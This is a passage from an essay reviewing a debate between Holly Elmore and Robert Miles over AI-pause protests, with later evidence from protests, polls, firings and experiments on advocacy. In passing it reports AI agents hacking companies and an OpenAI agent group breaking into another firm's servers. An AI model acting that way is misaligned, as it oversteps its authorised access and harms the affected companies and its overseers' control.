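Near the end, Elmore said it would really help if people just got out of the way of advocacy. Asked what was in the way, she guessed that the biggest obstacle was people's belief that advocacy would hurt their job prospects, because AI companies wouldn't like the protests. She had no idea how true this was. She suspected that people overestimated the danger, or found it convenient to believe in because they had other reasons for not wanting to change their minds.

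The reply was that this sounded like "straightforward cowardice". There might be a case for keeping access and avoiding conflict, but it seemed like an after-the-fact excuse, and nobody was going to get fired for saying what they believed. That last prediction was confident, but it didn't quite answer Elmore's point, because a company can keep outspoken staff and still prefer not to hire someone who has protested outside its office.

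Elmore's own plans gave applicants some reason to be cautious. She told The Inside View a few months later that protesters might have unusual influence over whether people took jobs at OpenAI. She said she knew people there who would never have joined if the job had carried a social stigma, and she hoped to create one. A company would have a motive not to hire people involved in such a campaign.

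The case for keeping access is also stronger than it appears in the dialogue. Some safety groups need the companies' cooperation, and people warned Elmore that confronting the companies would hurt one of these groups. Many of them didn't disagree with her aims but wanted her to wait for a warning shot, an AI accident bad enough to alarm the public. She answered that somebody has to organize a movement before such an accident, which might never happen. She also thought the companies had captured the safety people they hired, who had once cared about the danger but were now loyal to their employers.

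Leahy and Gabe made the charge of cowardice at greater length four days after the dialogue appeared. They argued that people who hide their wish to stop AGI in order to keep their ties with AI companies are lying for personal gain, and that each of them makes it harder for others to speak openly. But they admitted that anyone who did speak openly would suffer personally in the short term. One reader objected that promoting a second-best policy isn't dishonest, since someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 as long as they don't hide their preference for $20.

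That post led to another LessWrong dialogue, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. One speaker, who had moved to Washington, had become more sympathetic to discretion. They had heard secondhand that someone had raised the risk of extinction and their congressional office then took that person less seriously. The other speaker, LessWrong team lead Habryka, replied that people in AI governance had spent years urging everyone to keep extinction out of the media. In his account, others finally ignored this advice after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close links to effective altruism, and their public warnings moved policy. He thought they could have done this at least a year earlier if people hadn't been protecting their standing with AI companies and officials.

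Habryka admitted that ChatGPT might explain the change instead. FTX collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the timing which of them mattered. He was more worried that people who discover a hidden network in government may never trust its members again. This is a serious drawback of seeking influence through private access, and anyone who defends that approach has to account for it.

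The opposite fear is that advocates will discredit the insiders. Elmore had answered two versions of it in her September essay. One was that companies would stop cooperating with the whole safety community, and the other was that clumsy newcomers would upset relationships in Washington. She thought both were possible, but that the newcomers were mostly where the Washington insiders had been about five years before and would probably learn. She also expected the public to be less likely to blame everyone in the field for one group's actions as more people formed their own opinions about AI risk.

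Elmore's main evidence came from animal advocacy. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, celebrated the meat company Tyson Foods' investment in a startup while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media. In her experience, radical vegans made it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get into institutions.

The comparison works best where a company can tell its critics from its partners. Elmore's description suggests this was harder in AI safety. She asked The Inside View's listeners to imagine climate activists and oil executives dating each other and going to the same parties. In a circle that small, a company might well blame a protester's friends for the protest.

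Miles was less opposed than Elmore to working at AI companies. In his later interview, he argued that some safety-minded people should take jobs there and try to influence the companies from within. Shapira thought their presence made reckless companies look responsible.

### Where they left it

Elmore came away with a clearer idea of the resistance she faced. She had sensed that people around her disliked advocacy, and Miles confirmed that this came from rationalist principles, instincts and tastes. She suspected that many others felt the same but wouldn't tell her. Miles said he understood his own attitude better, and he thought her activism was quite different from the stereotype. One participant now leaned toward thinking that rationalists who refuse to consider advocacy seriously are failing by their own standards, but was not fully convinced.

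Elmore and Miles did not settle whether campaigning would bring a safe pause closer, whether it would gradually distort the campaigner's judgement, or whether AI companies would punish people for it. Elmore didn't want Miles to stop caring about accuracy or to change what he was doing, since his videos seemed to be working.

They agreed most closely on why each had ended up in their job. Elmore said she had looked for a campaign to join and found none, which reminded Miles of his own years alone on YouTube. She felt there was a lot she didn't know, but she guaranteed that nobody better qualified had been willing to do the work. Miles said, "None of this makes me want to actually do it," but it did make him want somebody to do it.

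## What protests, surveys and experiments have shown since

Elmore and Miles had little evidence to draw on in October 2023. Much of the evidence since then comes from single cases, which can show that a danger is real but not how common it is. Polls record people's answers but seldom what changed their minds. Experiments can isolate a cause, but they usually test reactions to a short text on a screen, which is very different from encountering a protest outside an office.

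### The Pentagon message

Elmore had claimed that a slogan loses specificity but not correctness. Her protest at OpenAI on 12 February 2024 made that claim harder to defend. She had planned a general protest against the company, but in January OpenAI deleted a line in its usage policy that ruled out "military and warfare" uses, and *Time* reported a week later that the company would take the Pentagon as a client. Elmore made this the subject of the protest's "small ask", a topical demand alongside the "big ask" of a pause. The announcement invited people to tell OpenAI, "Stop working with the Pentagon!"

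OpenAI had changed only its usage policy, which tells customers what they may do with its public service, but Elmore's first version accused the company of changing its charter, the document that sets out its mission. She found the mistake before the protest, corrected it and added a note admitting it.

Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, thought the corrected version was still misleading. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* ("EA" is short for effective altruist), Samin (2024) pointed out that it didn't mention OpenAI's work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on open-source cybersecurity tools, or the company's discussions about how to prevent suicide among veterans. He said it also left out that OpenAI's policy still banned using the service to develop weapons or harm people. The old policy wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from building weapons either, he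 argued, because the company could always have signed a separate agreement with the military.

The day after the protest, Samin talked to three participants who were surprised to learn this. They agreed that the message had been misleading, though they would gladly have come to a protest about OpenAI's recklessness in general. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they thought OpenAI was helping the Pentagon with military uses that might benefit Israel. Samin suggested that a good test for any protest is whether people become more likely to attend as they learn more of the facts. One of his housemates no longer wanted to go after learning more.

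Elmore replied that the charter error was an honest mistake. She had quoted the real charter in an early draft and then started calling both documents the charter, and her proofreaders missed it. She was horrified when she noticed, spent hours tracking down every place she had said it, and told the protesters right away. It also hadn't occurred to her that people would assume the work involved weapons, because she and her proofreaders knew the subject too well to read the announcement as a stranger would. She still thought it reasonable to oppose the cybersecurity work as a first step toward deeper military involvement.

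That fear turned out to have some basis. In June 2025 the US Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million that covered warfighting as well as administration. But the earlier announcement had let people think that OpenAI was already doing military work, rather than that it might do so later.

Samin had raised the problem on 31 January, almost two weeks before the protest. He told Elmore that her wording might mislead people who didn't know the context, and suggested saying outright that the known work was on cybersecurity. Elmore said she had found his criticisms confusing. She took him to be asking for more detail than a short announcement could hold, and she thought many rationalists underestimate how much extra words can weaken advocacy. She had made the same argument to Miles about slogans. In this case she dismissed a correct warning because of it, when one more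 sentence would have fixed the problem.

Elmore later said she would have removed the language implying that OpenAI was a hypocrite, which made little sense once the charter was no longer part of the story. She blamed the rush of organizing and denied that she had needed a "soldier mindset", meaning the habit of defending a position instead of checking it. In an edit, she acknowledged that protesting might require some of that mindset and that it might take a toll.

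Her account of the slip also supports Miles. She said hearing herself repeat the wrong word had half convinced her that OpenAI had crossed a much more serious line. Miles had warned of this effect, though she had not chosen the word to persuade anyone.

Whether she meant to mislead anyone is a separate question. Samin first wrote that he wasn't accusing her personally, but later suspected that she had known. They gave conflicting accounts of what they had told each other in private. A commenter suggested replacing "deceptive" with "misleading", since deception implies intent, and the public evidence supports only "misleading".

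Elmore also lost some trust over the protest among people who shared her aims. One commenter wrote that a newcomer who discovered the omission would be unlikely to listen to the organization again. The commenter added that people who conclude that both sides are spinning the facts tend to do nothing, which helps whichever side has more power. Another commenter, who helped run LessWrong, had gone to an earlier protest but stayed away from this one, and now worried that organizers would count anyone at a pause protest as a supporter of some unrelated demand.

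### Where the two speakers went

Miles spoke at PauseAI's conference in London in June 2025. Speaking to campaigners is closer to explaining than to organizing, but it publicly associated him with work he had not wanted to do himself in 2023.

Elmore changed more. By August 2026 she had broken with the rationalists and effective altruists and moved from San Francisco to Washington. Shapira interviewed her about the move in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She had expected Pause AI US to spend much of its time protesting at AI companies, but it now concentrated on getting constituents to talk to their elected representatives. She thought the early protests were worthwhile because they drew a lot of news coverage for their size and answered the question of why nobody was in the street if AI was so dangerous. She thought other groups could now run such protests,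 though she still spoke at one in San Francisco in March 2026.

Elmore had also become much harsher about safety researchers who join AI companies. She called Joe Carlsmith, who had gone to Anthropic, a sellout, and said that nobody serious about safety could work there. When Dean Ball, a policy writer, joined OpenAI, she said he would rather have gone to Anthropic. Shapira objected that she couldn't know this. She answered that she was "down to speculate more than you're supposed to in debate", and that the AI industry depended on people being given the benefit of the doubt.

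Miles had feared that campaigning would distort an advocate's judgement over years, and this looks like an example, because Elmore was asserting things about other people's motives that she could not check. She had also stopped accepting replies on Twitter because they took too much time and made her too heated. Her reasons are understandable, but readers' replies had corrected her mistake about Llama 2 in 2023.

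There are other explanations, however. Elmore was already angry with her community when she started campaigning, so the work may have revealed her temperament more than it formed it. She told Shapira that she could follow the norms of debate when the setting called for them. She had probably not lost the ability to doubt, either, since she put the chance of an AI disaster at 50 to 60%, higher than before, and added that people might get lucky.

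### Crowds, and what drew them

The separate groups Miles had wanted were hardly possible in 2023. Two people attended the first PauseAI protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office.

By 2026 there were several groups, and they often marched together. On 28 February, according to PauseAI (2026), more than 300 people walked past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to demand that company heads publicly support a pause. Pull the Plug, a group concerned mainly with the harms of current AI, helped organize the march. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, kept the two groups' demands and sign-up pages separate. He had noticed that most people in AI safety like broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings when they meet the partners. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a participant describes chanting "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" but not "Stop the slop!",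 because low-quality AI content wasn't their concern. The participant might not come again if PauseAI organized a protest with a group the participant disliked.

Crowd estimates for the same march offer a small check on honesty. *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer's account on the website of the climate group Extinction Rebellion UK, put the crowd at "thousands". PauseAI also had reason to exaggerate, but it reported a few hundred in both its press release and its review of the year.

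Later protests varied widely in size. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 October 2026, as part of a walkout across 50 American cities. Irreplaceable, a new nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions, organized the walkout, and some signs were about data centers' water use. A month later, PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to its largest rally yet, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

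In September, tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days. Protests probably weren't the main cause of this growth. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) linked it to news of AI agents hacking companies and to warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Miller said that the campaign had grown steadily for three years before everything changed in a week.

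This partly supports Elmore's case for organizing before a warning shot, since a group already existed for people to join in September. But a new group might have signed up almost as many people that week. Irreplaceable, founded in August, was coordinating rallies in 50 cities by October, so three years of preparation may be less necessary than she thought.

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat server. The messages don't establish that the group influenced him. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Neither Elmore nor Miles had discussed violence as a possible risk of raising the alarm.

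### Careers

One participant in the dialogue had predicted that nobody would get fired for saying what they believed. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, covers both sides. OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust" by violating its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

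The researchers said that OpenAI had put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak believed he lost his job over how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate how a group of its AI agents broke into another company's servers. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, and they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

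Even on the researchers' account, this is weak evidence about protest, because the dispute concerned what employees told an evaluator, while Elmore's point was about getting hired. Still, it makes the prediction in the dialogue look too confident.

A closer case involves the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that hired John Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him little more than two weeks later. Transformer reported that clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. So an advocate can lose a job over public statements even if the employer isn't an AI company. But few employers would have kept a spokesman after that remark, so the case is weak evidence of how they would treat someone who had held a sign reading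 "Pause AI".

### What people tell pollsters

The polls that had so relieved Elmore in 2023 came from YouGov, which found that 58 to 61% of Americans supported a pause on some large AI experiments, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked the question again in somewhat more neutral terms and found 51% in favor and 25% opposed. Supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one, but the change in wording may have lowered support by up to ten points.

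Later polls asked about more drastic measures. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) cites a British survey by YouGov and the campaign group Control AI in which 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. In a 2025 survey of Americans by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. In 2026 Elmore told Shapira that 60 to 80% of the public supported her organization's platform, depending on the question.

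The questions are too different to treat these figures as a rise from 51% to 64%. The 2023 polls asked about a temporary halt to experiments, and the 2025 survey asked about a technology that didn't exist yet. The later question is closer to what Elmore means by a pause, since it puts the burden of proof on developers. Groups that want strict limits also paid for some of these polls and chose the questions.

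People can also support a pause without sharing Elmore's reasons. In a 2025 Seismic poll described by Transformer, existential risk came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. An NBC News poll found that voters felt worse about AI, on balance, than about the US immigration enforcement agency ICE. Elmore had told Miles that people basically had the right idea. People do seem to want AI slowed down, but many are thinking of jobs, surveillance or their children. This suits her plan to unite people with different reasons behind one demand, but it also means a government could satisfy much of the public without doing anything about the risk of extinction.

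None of these polls shows that protests changed anyone's mind. Most Americans in the YouGov polls already supported a pause months before Elmore's first protest, and people have since had many other reasons to worry about AI. In October 2025, Miller posted a poll in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* (2023) that asked Effective Altruism Forum readers whether the effect of protests for a pause on the world had been good, bad or negligible. He intended to settle a prediction market with the result. But the poll measured only those readers' opinions, and they had been arguing about the matter for two years with little evidence.

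### What experiments add

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common fear that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

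This gives some support to Elmore's belief that people who see a protest sign take away a general sense of danger. But the participants read headlines on a screen, and people who become more worried may not go on to back a particular policy or write to a legislator. The experiments also didn't test Miles's worry about weak arguments, because nobody challenged the headlines.

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether scientists lose credibility when they campaign. They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of a finding to a call for a specific policy. Participants found him about as credible when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants as when he only gave information. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear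 power plants, and none of the statements changed participants' trust in climate scientists as a group.

So the policy seems to matter more than the act of advocating one. If scientists lose trust mainly for unpopular or surprising proposals, the polls suggest that an AI researcher could call for a pause without losing much trust. However, climate scientists largely agree about the danger of climate change, and AI researchers have no such agreement about AI. The experiment also measured the general public's trust, whereas the commenter who worried about losing machine learning engineers had a more expert and skeptical audience in mind.

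Party politics may be more damaging. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Jiuyun Zhang told some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who were told this trusted the journal much less and were less willing to get information about covid from it. Biden supporters' responses hardly changed. Endorsing a candidate goes further than asking for a pause, but the result supports the concern in Elmore's September essay that the issue could become partisan.

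Elmore's theory that radicals make moderates look reasonable has experimental support. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described animal rights and climate movements to 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when the same movement also contained a radical one. The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not from a radical agenda alone. Elmore combined a radical demand with peaceful, legal protest, so the experiment gives little reason to think that her demand made licensing or monitoring easier to pass.

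These studies all measure how advocacy affects its audience, but Miles was at least as worried about how it affects the advocate. The best evidence on that comes from competitive debating, where organizers randomly assign each team a side. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed debaters at international competitions. Once debaters knew their side, their beliefs about the relevant facts shifted toward it, and they became more confident that it was right. Neither an hour of hearing the other side's arguments nor a much larger reward for accurate answers undid this.

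This is nearly the distortion Miles described, and it appeared in debaters who had no stake in the question and knew their positions had been assigned at random. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, so advocacy may distort judgement without ruining it. Elmore already believed in a pause before she argued for one, so her beliefs may have had less room to move. But she has been arguing for it for three years, while the debaters had only a single round.
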